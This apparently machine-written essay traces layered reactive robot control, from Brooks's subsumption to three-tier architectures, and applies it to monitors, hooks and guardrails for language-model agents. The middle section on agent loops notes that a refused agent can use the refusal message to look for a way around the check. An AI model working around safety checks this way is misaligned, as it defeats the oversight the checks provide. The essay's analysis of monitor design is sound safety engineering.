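# Subsumption and layered reactive control in robotics as a precedent for the safety of language-model agents

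## Planners, reflexes and language-model agents

Subsumption is a way of organising the software that controls a robot. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced it in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). It is the best-known form of layered reactive control, in which several controllers run at once and the quick ones respond to the sensors without waiting for a plan. Every such design needs a rule for when controllers issue conflicting commands, such as one driving the wheels forward while another stops them. Roboticists have worked on that rule for four decades and have produced several incompatible answers. Engineers now face a similar problem with agents built on large language models, which propose actions that other software carries out, and a number of papers from 2026 borrow the roboticists' designs to deal with it.

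### Sense, plan, act

Until about 1985, most AI researchers divided a mobile robot's control system into three parts. A sensing system turned raw sonar or camera data into a world model, a description of what is where. A planner used the model and a goal to work out a sequence of actions, and an execution system carried them out. In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, a 1998 chapter from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Gat calls this the sense-plan-act approach and identifies two features of it. Information flows only one way, from sensors to model to plan to motors. Running a plan is like running a computer program, so all the difficult work happens before the robot moves.

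The Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a television camera, took 10 to 15 minutes to travel each metre. Its programmer, Hans Moravec, describes in *The Stanford Cart and the CMU Rover* how it rolled a metre, stopped to take pictures, computed for a long time, planned a new path and rolled again. Moravec reported in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980) that the Cart completed several 20-metre indoor courses in about five hours each. Outdoors it steered round two obstacles and hit a third. Moravec blamed this largely on harsh lighting, which gave poor pictures, and on shadows that moved while the Cart crept along. Replanning after every metre is more cautious than planning once and then driving, but the Cart was still too slow to cope with the moving shadows.

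Moving shadows are a case of the first weakness that Gat finds in sense-plan-act, which is that the world may change during planning and the finished plan may no longer fit. The second weakness is that one unexpected outcome during execution can put every later step in the wrong context. For example, a robot plans to drive three metres, turn left and drive two metres through a doorway. If its wheels slip and it covers only two and a half metres, it still turns left and ends up facing the wall beside the door. The plan includes no check that would detect the error. Gat reports that people in the field called the result "running researcher syndrome", because somebody had to chase the robot and press its emergency stop button.

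Gat traces both weaknesses to the robot's stored information about the world, which gradually stops matching it. The reactive school's remedy was, roughly, to store as little as possible and read the sensors afresh each time. But sensors fail too. A sonar pulse that strikes a smooth wall at an angle can bounce away and never return, so the wall disappears from the readings, and a robot without memory has no basis for treating it as still there. Gat concludes that planning was never sufficient for intelligent behaviour, but that this does not make it unnecessary. Many later designs therefore keep a planner and add a faster component, whose outputs can conflict with the planner's.

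### A person steps in front of the robot

In a hypothetical example, a robot is following its planner's route across a room at one metre per second when a person steps out 1.5 metres ahead. The planner needs two seconds to produce a new route, so with no other component the robot reaches the person half a second before that route is ready. A second component could read a distance sensor twenty times a second and command a stop whenever anything is closer than two metres. The robot would then travel at most five centimetres before the next reading, which leaves nearly the whole distance for braking.

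The *planner*, which roboticists also call the deliberator, is the slow part of such a system and reasons about future states before choosing actions. The *reactive controller* is faster and maps current sensor readings to commands with little or no memory. A single rule that does this is called a *reflex*.

Gat gives a real example from Alfred, a cylindrical robot a foot across with a ring of twelve sonars, which competed in a robot contest in 1993. One safety rule ran on Alfred all the time:

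- after a collision while moving forward, back up slowly for a few seconds;
- after a collision while moving backward, stop for a few seconds;
- with an obstacle close in front, stop;
- with an obstacle somewhat further off, slow down;
- otherwise, gradually speed up to a maximum.

A single detection slowed Alfred at once, but it regained speed only after several clear readings in a row, so a few lost sonar echoes did little harm. The rule took no account of where Alfred was going. A companion rule steered the robot away from obstacles on one side but did not pick a direction when an obstacle was straight ahead. The sensor readings gave no basis for that choice, and Gat left it to a slower part of the system.

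A *layer* is one level in a stack of such components. *Hierarchical Control*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives a common definition in which each layer treats everything beneath it as a virtual body that sends it observations and receives its commands. Lower layers run faster and look less far ahead. The textbook's delivery robot has a top layer that holds a list of places to visit. It passes the coordinates of the next place to a middle layer, with a limit of 200 steps. The middle layer heads for those coordinates and turns left whenever a whisker sensor touches something. It finally reports whether the robot has arrived, but sends the top layer no information about the obstacle. Dividing decisions this way prevents some conflicts, since the top layer never issues steering commands that could clash with the middle layer's.

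Suppose a robot is in a room with a person, and its planner's route requires it to keep moving while its reflex commands a stop. The system needs *arbitration*, a rule that determines which command takes effect when its parts conflict. "The reflex always wins" is a good rule for protecting the person. But if the sensor has picked up a stray reflection from a polished cabinet, the same rule leaves the robot stopped on an empty floor, unable to act on the correct map in its planner. In subsumption, the higher layers suppress the outputs of the lower ones, contrary to the popular picture of a layered robot, in which the reflex overrules the planner.

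Knowing that one layer sits above another does not tell you which can override the other, because people order layers by different criteria. Poole and Mackworth order theirs by speed and foresight, and Brooks by levels of competence. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for software agents with seven levels ordered by time scale, from a single action that takes seconds to a goal that takes a week.

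"Fast" and "slow" are also relative, and Gat measures both against the rate at which the environment changes. A planner could do the reactive controller's job itself if it were quick enough or the environment changed slowly enough, but in 1998 Gat thought nobody could build a planner that quick for realistic environments. The Cart took a quarter of an hour per metre, which was tolerable in a room full of still furniture but too slow outdoors, where the sun moved. A language model that takes ten seconds to respond is far too slow to drive a car but fast enough to edit a file that nobody else is touching.

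### The loop of a language-model agent

A *language-model agent* is a large language model run in a loop: the model proposes an action, and ordinary software executes it and returns the result to the model. Each proposed action, such as running a command, editing a file or making a payment, is a *tool call*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, documents its coding agent's loop with an example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The model first issues a call to run the tests, and the software returns three failures. The model then issues calls to read two files and receives their contents. Next it proposes an edit and another test run, and all three tests pass. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call.

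This loop suffers less than sense-plan-act from the second weakness Gat describes. Each result returns to the model before it chooses its next step, so a failed step need not spoil the ones that follow. The first weakness remains, since the model's information about a file or an account balance is only as recent as its last reading. The bare loop also has no equivalent of Alfred's safety rule. Such a rule has to be added, and there are three places to add it.

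The earliest point at which a check can run is before the model reads an input. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developers can attach a check that examines each prompt and can block it or add information alongside it, but cannot rewrite it. Such a check can stop a forbidden request, but it cannot predict what the model will do with a request it allows.

A check can also run between a proposed tool call and its execution, when the exact command is available. It can block the command, refer it to a person, or change its arguments. Anthropic gives the example of a short script that blocks commands that delete whole directories. *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) puts a check in the same position in a generic agent loop, where software compares each proposed step with a set of policies and repairs any violation before a tool runs. When Claude Code refuses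 a call outright, the model receives the refusal as the result of the call. According to Anthropic, it then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The agent can therefore use the explanation to look for a way around the check, whereas a robot whose wheels have stopped may get no explanation.

The last place for a check is after the result comes back. A check there is too late to stop the action, such as deleting a file, but it can still change what the model reads before choosing its next action, for example by removing a password from the output.

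OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes much the same arrangement under other names. Input guardrails check the request, tool guardrails check the arguments and results of a tool call, output guardrails check the final answer, and a human approval step pauses the run before an action with side effects. When several agents work in a chain, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the agent that writes the final answer. OpenAI therefore advises developers who want every tool call checked to put the validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

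A *monitor* is the component that judges whether a proposed action may go ahead. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes the standard monitor for language-model agents as a guard model, a second model that labels each proposed action safe or unsafe, and argues for adding a third option, asking the user. A monitor that only approves or refuses actions issues no commands of its own, whereas Alfred's reflex issued commands directly from the sensors, whatever the rest of the software was doing. This difference matters for arbitration because something else must decide what happens after a monitor refuses an action.

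An arbitration rule is also needed for whether the planner's action can proceed when the monitor gives no answer. In Claude Code, if such a check crashes or times out, the tool call usually continues through the ordinary permission process, unless the developer has configured failures to block it. For cybersecurity work, by contrast, OpenAI recommends blocking the action if the review times out.

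### Why the comparison is being made now

Some of the borrowing comes from engineers who want language models to help run physical equipment. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey this work for robots, power grids and other networked machines. The difficulty, as they put it, is that a language model is slow and gives different outputs to the same prompt, while control engineers have spent decades proving that their systems stay stable. Their solution is a slow supervisor over a fast controller. In simplified notation, the command at time *t* is

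*u*(*t*) = κ(*x*(*t*); θₖ)

where *x*(*t*) is the current state of the machine, κ is the fast control law, and θₖ is a set of parameters from the model's most recent successful call, such as a target value or a limit. The fast controller acts on *x* at millisecond rates. The model renews θ every few seconds or minutes, and in between the old values stay in force.

The model computes θ from data that are out of date by the time it finishes, which is the first weakness Gat identified, in a new setting. Du and Chan treat this as a delay, which control engineers have methods for analysing. They treat a failed call as a lost message, after which the controller keeps its previous parameters, and a plausible but wrong answer as a disturbance of limited size. Their stability argument depends heavily on that last assumption, because somebody has to establish the limit, and it is not obvious how to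 bound the error in an instruction from a language model. They offer the argument as a design template, not a theorem, and name the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

Researchers have also applied these ideas to agents that don't control physical machines. *From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (Kadir, 2026) describes a mathematics tutor in which several rule-based components propose teaching moves, an orchestrator chooses among them, and a language model only puts the chosen move into words. If a student asks for a hint before attempting the problem, a component called EthicsBot blocks it. In 2,400 simulated runs, the tutor followed its teaching constraints every time, compared with 62.4% for a single language model that both made the decisions and wrote the replies. The perfect score is unsurprising, since fixed rules pick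 the move before the model writes anything. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) go further in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, where they argue that no single layer of checks can make a language-model agent safe.

Kadir cites subsumption as the model for the tutor's order of priority and puts safety at the top, where nothing can suppress it. Brooks put collision avoidance at the bottom, where higher layers can suppress it. Both designs let higher layers suppress lower ones, but they resolve conflicts between safety and the task in opposite ways. An architecture's name is therefore a poor guide to what a system will do in such a conflict, which is the case that matters most. Predicting the outcome requires knowing how the system resolves disagreements between the planner and a simpler, faster component, and how that mechanism can fail.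 A further question for language-model agents is whether a method roboticists developed for wheels and motors still works when the disputed action is making a payment or deleting a file.

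## How higher layers override lower ones in subsumption

Brooks divided his robot's control system by what the robot should be able to do, whereas earlier designers had divided theirs into processing stages. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* lists eight levels of competence. At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects, at level 1 it also wanders about, and at level 2 it heads for distant places that look reachable. At level 3 it builds maps and plans routes, and at level 7 it reasons about how objects behave and changes its plans accordingly. When he published the paper, Brooks had built levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2, so the closest thing to a planner in the original system was a module that steered towards one chosen point.

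### Modules and wires

Each layer is a network of small modules, and each module is a *finite state machine*, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of named states. In each state it does one of four things: send a message, update a variable, choose between two next states, or wait for a message or a timer. No module needed more than sixteen states. Modules can store a little data but share no memory, so they can affect each other only through messages.

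The messages travel along one-way wires, and the receiver sends no acknowledgement. An input holds only the latest message, so if a second one arrives before the module has read the first, the first is lost. Brooks says this happens quite often. It hardly matters for sonar readings, since the newest is the most useful, but it matters more for a single command because the sender can detect the loss only by checking whether the robot moved.

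A module in a higher layer can interfere with a lower one in two ways. In *suppression*, the higher module's message replaces the lower module's usual input and blocks the source of that input for a set time. In *inhibition*, the message blocks the lower module's output for a set time without replacing it.

Subsumption resolves conflicts between modules using only these two operations. No component holds a list of priorities or picks a winner. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, argues that this rejection of central control distinguishes Brooks's approach more than his better-known rejection of internal models does. The practical drawback is that you have to read the wiring to find out which module prevails in a conflict.

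### An obstacle appears

Suppose that only level 0 is running, the robot is standing in the middle of a room, and a person walks towards it. The Sonar module turns the readings from twelve sonars into a map of nearby obstacles. The Feelforce module treats every detected point as pushing the robot away and adds up the pushes. Leaving out a constant, the total is

**F** = −Σ **u**ᵢ / *d*ᵢ²

where *d*ᵢ is the distance to point *i* and **u**ᵢ is the direction from the robot to that point. A person at half the distance pushes four times as hard. Once the total is large enough, the Runaway module sends a command to move away. The Turn module rotates the robot on the spot and passes the rest of the movement to the Forward module, which drives.

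The Collide module reads the same map and sends a halt message whenever something is directly ahead. It does not check whether the robot is moving, and a halt has no effect on a stationary robot. If Runaway sends the robot away from the person and towards a wall, Collide stops it and Runaway tries again. During a movement, Turn ignores new commands from every layer, but Forward still responds to a halt. Collide is therefore the only one of these modules that can interrupt a movement.

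At level 1, the Wander module produces a random heading about every ten seconds. The Avoid module adds this heading to the force from Feelforce and sends the result to Turn, suppressing Runaway's command. If Wander's heading is north and the person is standing to the north-west, the force pushes south-east, so Avoid's heading is somewhat east of north. Runaway still computes a retreat to the south-east, but its command no longer reaches Turn. The robot keeps clear of the person because Avoid repeats Runaway's calculation. If a programming error made Avoid leave out the force, its command would still replace Runaway's, and only Collide could prevent a collision.

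Level 2 starts when the robot has been idle for a few seconds. The Whenlook module inhibits Wander so the robot stays still while other modules search for a corridor of free space. The Pathplan module then sends headings towards the end of the corridor. These suppress Wander's headings at the input to Avoid, which still bends the course around the person before any command reaches the motors. Pathplan's only information about the detour comes from a module that adds up the robot's actual movements.

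| Higher module | What it does to a lower signal | What still acts on obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid (level 1) | Replaces Runaway's command to Turn | Avoid's own use of the force, and Collide |
| Whenlook (level 2) | Blocks Wander's heading | Runaway and Collide |
| Pathplan (level 2) | Replaces Wander's heading to Avoid | Avoid and Collide |

The robot avoids obstacles while following Pathplan's headings only because Pathplan's output goes into Avoid, where it replaces Wander's headings. If Brooks had connected that output directly to Turn, it would have bypassed Avoid's corrections too.

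### Overriding the halt reflex

None of these three modules affects the halt signal. In the 1986 design, the only wire Brooks describes onto the halt line comes from Collide. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) says that the halt reflex of the same robot, by then named Allen, "operated autonomously and unchanged" under the wandering layer. Leaving the halt signal alone was a design choice for this one robot, and the architecture did not require it.

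Brooks had made a different choice a few months earlier. A laboratory memo of September 1985, also titled *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, gives the complete wiring code for an earlier version of level 2, which he had tested only in simulation. Two of that level's modules interfere with the reflexes. One, called Grabber, stops the robot before a new goal takes effect. It sends its own halt and inhibits Runaway for two seconds. Brooks admits that the robot cannot avoid approaching objects during that time.

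The other, called Straighten, turns the robot on the spot at the end of a journey so that it faces the right way. It also inhibits Collide's halt signal for 2.5 seconds. Brooks explains that a robot turning on the spot cannot drive into anything, but Collide may still react as the robot's front sweeps past an obstacle. The higher layer prevents this false alarm using information about the movement that the reflex lacks.

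The code also contains a small hazard that Brooks does not discuss. Straighten cuts off Runaway's commands to the motors for 1.5 seconds but blocks Collide for 2.5 seconds. If the turn finishes early, then for about a second Runaway could start the robot moving with no halt reflex to stop it. This would probably do little harm on a slow robot, but the gap is easy to miss because each number looks reasonable until you compare the two lines.

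A reflex in subsumption stays in force only where nothing is wired to suppress it. Brooks describes later robots that show both outcomes. Tom and Jerry were a pair of toy cars whose top layer chased moving objects. Nothing suppressed the stopping reflex in their lowest layer, so they followed their targets without hitting them. Squirt, a robot weighing about 50 grams, had a lowest layer that made it search for darkness and stop there. After a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, its second layer suppressed this hiding behaviour and drove it into the open, towards where the noise had come from. When that movement timed out, the light sensor took effect again and Squirt looked for a new place to hide.

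Some engineers have wanted lower layers to override higher ones. *Subsumption and fuzzy-logic, experiments in behavior-based control of mobile robots* describes a modified controller, tested on a wheeled robot, that reverses the usual priority in this way. This is closer to the popular picture of a reflex that overrules the planner. The paper reports a marked improvement in steering around obstacles when the controller also blended commands using fuzzy logic, so the result is not evidence that the reversal itself helped.

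### When a higher layer produces nothing

Brooks argues that this arrangement is robust mainly because a higher layer can take control only by sending replacement data. If it fails to produce a result in time, the lower layers keep running and the robot still behaves sensibly, though it attempts less. For example, when Pathplan stops sending headings, Wander's headings reach Avoid again. In simulation, the robot went back to wandering after it reached its last goal. But in that case a module had finished its task, and Brooks reports no test in which he made one fail.

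The robustness claim also depends on timing, because suppression outlasts the message that causes it. In the 1985 code, one heading from Pathplan suppresses Wander for 15 seconds. If Pathplan crashed just after sending it, the robot could not start wandering again until the 15 seconds were up. By 1990 Brooks had changed the rule so that each message held the wire for only two ticks of the robot's clock, about 0.08 seconds on most of his machines. A higher module then had to keep sending messages to keep control, much as a train driver has to keep holding a dead man's handle. This change makes the claim considerably stronger.

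The argument doesn't cover inhibition, which sends no replacement data, so Grabber could block Runaway and leave nothing in its place. It also doesn't cover a higher module that sends bad commands on time, because that module keeps control for as long as it keeps sending.

Allen, which was about 17 inches across and 30 inches tall, spent only a few hours moving around a laboratory and a machine room in the physical tests. The 1986 paper reports no collisions, but adds that the moving obstacles had "been careful to move slowly". Under level 0 alone, two people could herd the robot through doorways and between rows of disk drives. Under level 2, it detoured around people who walked in front of it and squeezed between closely spaced obstacles to reach its goal. The tests showed that a robot can avoid obstacles without stopping to plan, a clear advance on the slow Stanford Cart. They are much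 weaker evidence of safety, because Brooks gives no count of encounters and nobody tested the robot with anything fast.

### Missing echoes, soda cans and the limits of layering

Gat reports that reactive robots sometimes hit obstacles whose sonar echoes had bounced away. Extra layers protect against a failed sensor only if some of them use a different sensor. Allen's layers would have offered little protection, because Collide and Feelforce both read the map from Sonar, and Runaway and Avoid both depend on Feelforce. A single missing echo could therefore hide a wall from both the reflex and the layers above it at once.

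The subsumption robot Herbert looked for empty soda cans in people's offices and took them away. Connell's report on it, *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*, describes more than 40 behaviours spread over 24 processors. The behaviours sent each other no messages. According to Brooks, each took its input from sensors and sent its output to an arbitration network that drove the motors, and they coordinated through the robot's effects on the world. For instance, one behaviour drove the robot until it was lined up with a can, and the arm's behaviours monitored the wheels and started searching when the wheels stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so Herbert would also take a can that a person handed to it.

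Brooks presents this as an advantage, since the robot can use a lucky opportunity without having planned for it. But stationary wheels may mean either that the robot has lined up with a can or that something is blocking its way. Gat calls Herbert very unreliable and says there is no record of it completing a can retrieval without a fault. He also says no later subsumption robot matched its abilities. Two simpler robots of the period, Tooth and Rocky III, used a layered design in which higher layers gave lower ones advice instead of replacing their outputs. Both collected objects reliably over dozens of trials. Gat concedes that Herbert's task was much harder, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the architecture.

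Hartley and Pipitone, who had tried subsumption themselves, published a more direct criticism in 1991, which Gat quotes at length. They say that coordination through the world was useful in only a few cases, because very similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts. Their main complaint is that the layers are not modular, because a higher layer connects to the inside of a lower one. Nobody can design the two independently, and even a small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle can force a redesign of the whole controller. They also found that ranking one behaviour above another was sometimes artificial, and wrote that "Sometimes the low level should override higher levels."

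Brooks's own publications give some support to the complaint about modularity. He presents level 0 as a system that designers finish, debug and never alter. Yet between the memo and the journal paper, as he moved from simulation to a physical robot, he split level 0's motor module in two and changed the repulsive force from the fifth power of distance to the square. In the memo he also says he is not completely happy that a level 0 module has an output that only level 2 uses, which is there because he already had level 2 in mind when he designed level 0. Arnold, in *Experiences with the subsumption architecture*, built a simulator to study the approach and had problems with redundant code and with how to divide up a task. Avoid has this kind of redundancy because it repeats Runaway's calculation.

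Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing a kilogram, walked over rough terrain under a controller that Brooks's group built layer by layer. The first layer made it stand, the next made it walk without any sensing, and later ones used force sensors, whiskers and heat detectors. Brooks says the group added each new ability without changing the network it had already debugged. So the method can work as he describes, at least when a task divides as neatly as walking does.

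In the same essay, Brooks responds in general terms to critics who often told him that some change to the environment would make his robots do the wrong thing. He argues that designing for obscure cases makes a system more complicated and so less robust, and that researchers should work on the difficulties that arise naturally. This is a reasonable research strategy but a poor rule for a safety reflex, whose purpose is to deal with rare events. To those who said the approach could never manage some harder task, he replies that supporters of symbolic AI were allowed to progress step by step and that he should be too. He also concedes that many simple modules are not guaranteed to produce useful behaviour together, and he lists getting more than about a dozen of them to work together productively among the unsolved problems. This problem is close to Hartley and Pipitone's complaint, and Herbert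 already had over 40 modules.

### Adding forces and counting votes

Suppression lets one module make the whole decision and discards the other's command. The main alternative is to combine their commands. In *Motor Schema — Based Mobile Robot Navigation* (Arkin, 1989), each behaviour, called a motor schema, produces a velocity vector, which gives a direction and a speed. One schema pulls the robot towards its goal, another keeps it on the path, and a separate schema for each obstacle pushes it away. A final module adds the vectors, keeps the total within limits and sends it to the motors. The push from an obstacle also depends on how certain the detection is, so a doubtful detection can have a smaller effect.

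Adding the outputs of different behaviours can fail badly when a bad option lies between two good ones. Suppose a pillar stands directly ahead of the robot. One behaviour outputs a turn of 30 degrees left and another a turn of 30 degrees right, and either would clear the pillar. The average of the two angles is zero, which sends the robot straight into it. Adding the outputs as vectors gives the same direction, because the sideways parts cancel and two vectors of length 1 combine into one of length 2 cos 30°, or about 1.73, pointing at the pillar.

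In Arkin's system the pillar would produce its own push, so the forces would more likely cancel and the robot would stop. Arkin calls such places dead spots and gives the example of an obstacle that completely blocks a sidewalk. He solves this by letting schemas communicate. The schema that keeps the robot on the sidewalk detects that the robot has stopped and weakens its own pull, which lets the robot go around the obstacle across the grass. In an indoor corridor the same schema must never weaken, or the robot would hit the wall, so the robot stops and requests a new route from a higher-level planner.

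Allen had the same problem, because Avoid also adds forces. When a sonar error placed a goal behind a wall, the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled, and the robot stayed still until Whenlook detected that it was idle and started a new search. Subsumption and force addition can therefore be combined, as Brooks did by using suppression between modules and addition inside Avoid.

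Rosenblatt (1997), in *DAMN*, a paper whose title stands for Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation, has behaviours vote on a set of possible actions. An arbiter, the component that settles the conflict, then selects the action that best satisfies the system's prioritised goals, with no need to average commands. With the pillar ahead, the votes might look like this:

| Course | Behaviour A | Behaviour B | Total |
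|---|---|---|---|
| 30° left | +1.0 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Straight ahead | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| 30° right | +0.4 | +1.0 | +1.4 |

The robot goes left. Voting works here because both behaviours can vote against the middle course, which a single preferred angle does not let them do. If each behaviour voted only for its preferred angle, with support tailing off on either side, the robot could still head straight for the pillar. Two equal bell-shaped curves centred on 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right add up to a single peak at zero once their standard deviation reaches 30 degrees. The totals for left and right are also close, so a little sensor noise could switch the winner back and forth as the robot approached the pillar.

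A bigger drawback for safety is that other votes can outweigh a warning. If an obstacle detector gives a course −1 and three other behaviours each give it +0.4, the total is +0.2 and the robot may take that course. A designer can give the detector more weight, but that weight must be large enough to outweigh every combination of the other votes. Engineers who want a warning to be final generally replace the vote with a monitor that can overrule the planner.

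### A lower layer that works without the model

The order of construction is the part of subsumption that transfers best to language-model agents. Brooks builds the bottom layer as a complete control system and debugs it thoroughly before adding another layer. Removing the upper layers at any point therefore still leaves a working robot.

In an agent that handles a company's bills, the lower layer could be an ordinary program that pays recurring bills from an approved list, up to a fixed limit, and holds everything else for a person. The developers can run this program for a month without a language model and check every payment. They then add the model, which might propose paying one supplier early or disputing another's invoice. If the model becomes unavailable, the program still pays the recurring bills. The fast controller in Du and Chan's design would also keep running, using the last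 parameters it received. A check that only approves or refuses tool calls would do nothing without a model to propose actions.

Subsumption's rule that higher layers override lower ones is harder to recommend here. Brooks's robustness argument covers a higher layer that stops producing output, but a language model can also fail by promptly proposing a plausible but mistaken payment. If the model's output could suppress the lower layer's, that payment would go through. The developers therefore have to decide separately whether the model may exceed the spending limit. Hartley and Pipitone's objection also applies if the model can edit the approved list, because the model is then changing the inside of the lower layer, and a month of clean payments is no longer evidence of what that layer will do.

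## The layer between planner and reflexes

Tooth and Rocky III were reliable, but each could do only the job it was programmed to do. Tooth searched for styrofoam cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb that served as a beacon. Somebody had to rewrite its program to give it another task. A planner could have supplied new tasks, but a step such as "go to the next room" doesn't specify which reactive behaviour to run, when to stop it, or what to do if it fails.

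According to Gat, at least three groups working more or less independently around 1990 added a component, the *sequencer*, to settle these questions. The sequencer chooses which reactive behaviours are active and handles their failures. Connell, who had built Herbert, used subsumption for his sequencer. Bonasso (1991), in *Integrating Reaction Plans and Layered Competences Through Synchronous Control*, used a different programming language and tested the result on two land robots and one underwater robot. Gat based his own version on a system by James Firby, whose 1989 thesis contains the earliest description of all three layers. Bonasso's group later adopted Firby's system too, so the designs were not wholly separate.

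### What each layer may store

Gat divides the layers by the information they store. The reactive controller stores as little as possible, the sequencer stores a record of past events, and the planner stores predictions. Suppose a robot is trying to leave a room with several doors. Its reactive controller steers around a chair using the current sonar readings. Its sequencer has recorded that the first door was shut. Its planner predicts, perhaps wrongly, that the second door leads to the shortest remaining route.

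Stored information can become outdated, so Gat keeps it away from the component that drives the motors. Predictions should cover only what is predictable, such as the layout of the corridors but not where people will be standing. But a controller without memory cannot detect harm that builds up over many steps. Gat presents this division as a summary of which algorithms had worked on robots, and does not derive it from theory.

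The reactive controller has to meet four conditions:

- Each cycle must finish within a fixed time, short enough for stable control, and use a fixed amount of memory.
- Anything the controller does store should expire after a fixed time, so that an error lasts no longer than that. Filters that smooth noisy readings are an exception.
- Stored information must not make the commands jump suddenly. Switching between behaviours is the sequencer's job.
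- The controller must detect its own failures, even though it cannot avoid them all. Gat calls this failing cognizantly.

Alfred's wall-following code shows why the last condition matters. The robot steered by its distance from the wall, measured by a sideways-facing sonar. If it turned too far towards a smooth wall, the echo bounced away and the wall seemed much farther than it was. A simple controller would then turn further towards the wall and hit it, unless another rule intervened. Gat's code ignored any reading much longer than the last known distance and turned the robot back to its heading at the last good reading. If Alfred travelled two metres without another good reading, it stopped, so it could still lose the wall but could not continue for long as if the wall were there.

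*Integrating Planning and Reacting in a Heterogeneous Asynchronous Architecture* (Gat, 1992) argues that unreliable methods can form a reliable system if the robot detects their failures. Suppose a robot has three ways of getting through a doorway, and each fails 30% of the time, independently of the others. If the robot detects every failure and tries the next method, all three fail in only 0.3³, or 2.7%, of cases. If it misses one failure in ten, the overall failure rate rises to about 6%, and in two-thirds of those failures the robot carries on as though it had passed through the doorway. The assumption of independence is optimistic, because a locked door would defeat all three methods.

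### Two ways to connect the planner

In the three-tier architecture 3T, the planner drives the sequencer. Bonasso, Firby and colleagues (1997) illustrate this in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents* with a robot that repairs a space station. The planner turns the day's jobs into a partially ordered list of tasks and starts on them. When a task requires attaching to the hull, the sequencer looks up a stored procedure, which has the robot approach and attach with a magnet if the hull is magnetic and use a gripper otherwise. The sequencer switches on the reactive behaviours for that method and a detector that reports when the robot has docked. It ends or replaces those behaviours when the detector reports success, time runs out, or the planner sends a change of plan.

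The reactive behaviours repeat every few milliseconds, the sequencer works in tenths of a second, and the planner takes seconds or tens of seconds. Each layer also handles its own kind of failure. In a simulation of the space station, users could break parts while the robot was working. If an attachment point failed, the sequencer picked another from a list, and the planner only adjusted the schedule. If an arm failed, the sequencer used the other arm. After more serious failures, the planner dropped that site, and after enough of them it dropped the plan and sent the robot back to its dock.

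Gat's architecture, ATLANTIS, reverses the relationship. The sequencer starts the planner and can stop it before it finishes. The planner puts its results in a database, and the sequencer uses them as advice. In an outdoor test, a prototype Mars rover called Robbie drove about 40 metres at two metres a minute to reach three goals, A, B and C. It first planned to visit them in the order B, A, C. On the way to A, it detected new obstacles. The planner, which was still running, now put C before A, and the sequencer switched goals.

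The difference affects arbitration between the planner and the sequencer. In 3T, a new plan can end whatever the robot is doing. In ATLANTIS, a plan has no effect until the sequencer uses it, so a late or bad plan does less damage. But the sequencer has to detect when it needs a plan, and it cannot look ahead. 3T's planner monitors the whole schedule. On a robot that navigated an office building, it could predict that the detour around a blocked corridor would take too long, and send the robot back to report failure.

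These papers don't compare the two arrangements by experiment. Gat attributes the choice mainly to programming languages, because Firby's was designed to represent plans and Gat's was not. The arrangements can also be mixed. A 3T sequencer can call a planning program for a specific answer, and an ATLANTIS sequencer can request a complete plan and follow it.

In either design, an emergency that interrupts a robot while it is using its arm may leave some modules running and the arm marked as busy. ATLANTIS therefore runs clean-up steps before an interrupted activity gives up control, and uses locks to stop activities that would interfere with each other from running at the same time.

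### Alfred's safety rule at work

Alfred's safety rule ran beneath both the sequencer and the planner. It slowed the robot after one detection but needed a run of clear readings to restore full speed. Sonar's typical mistake indoors is to miss an obstacle, so a clear reading is much weaker evidence than a detection. If half of all echoes went missing at random and Alfred needed ten clear readings in a row, it would return to full speed in front of an obstacle only about once in a thousand tries. If it needed only one, it would do so half the time. A false detection would only make Alfred drive slowly for a short time.

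This protection is weaker when the errors are not random. A long smooth wall at a constant angle can deflect every echo, and then more readings do not help. Gat claims only that Alfred slowed down reliably in cluttered areas, which have surfaces at many angles.

The collision response comes first in the rule and is an exception to the usual division of labour. Alfred detected a collision from the current in its motors, by which time the drive mechanism was under strain. If the robot had simply stopped, the motor controller would have held the wheels still and kept the strain in place, so Alfred backed up for a few seconds instead. To do this it had to remember the collision, but the memory expired after a few seconds, as the conditions require. Gat says the response ideally belonged in the sequencer, but put it in the reactive controller because it had to be quick.

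Alfred's sequencer handled tasks that the safety rule could not. In the first event of the 1993 contest, the robot had to leave a furnished room through one of three possible doors without knowing its position. It wandered for a minute and recorded how far it got in each direction, which gave it a rough position. The sequencer then tried the doors in turn, with a time limit for each. Alfred came second without needing its planner.

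In the second event Alfred had a map of a maze but did not know its starting point. It found a wall and followed it for two metres to make sure it was not an obstacle. The sequencer recorded each turn, and the planner searched the map for a place with the same series of turns. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, although it had no sensor to detect the coffeepot it was looking for, so somebody had to tell it when it was near. One person wrote all the contest-specific code in three days. Gat points out that the planning was a trivial exhaustive search and argues that the sequencer made such simple planning sufficient.

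### How the Remote Agent stopped

The sequencing code for Alfred later grew into a programming language called ESL. NASA engineers used ESL for the middle layer of the Remote Agent, an AI system that took control of the spacecraft Deep Space 1 in May 1999. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the Remote Agent's three main parts. The planner turned goals, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours, into a schedule of tasks. The executive, or sequencer, broke each task into commands and requested a new plan when it could not repair the current one. Livingstone, a diagnosis program, inferred the state of each device from the executive's commands and the sensor readings, and suggested repairs.

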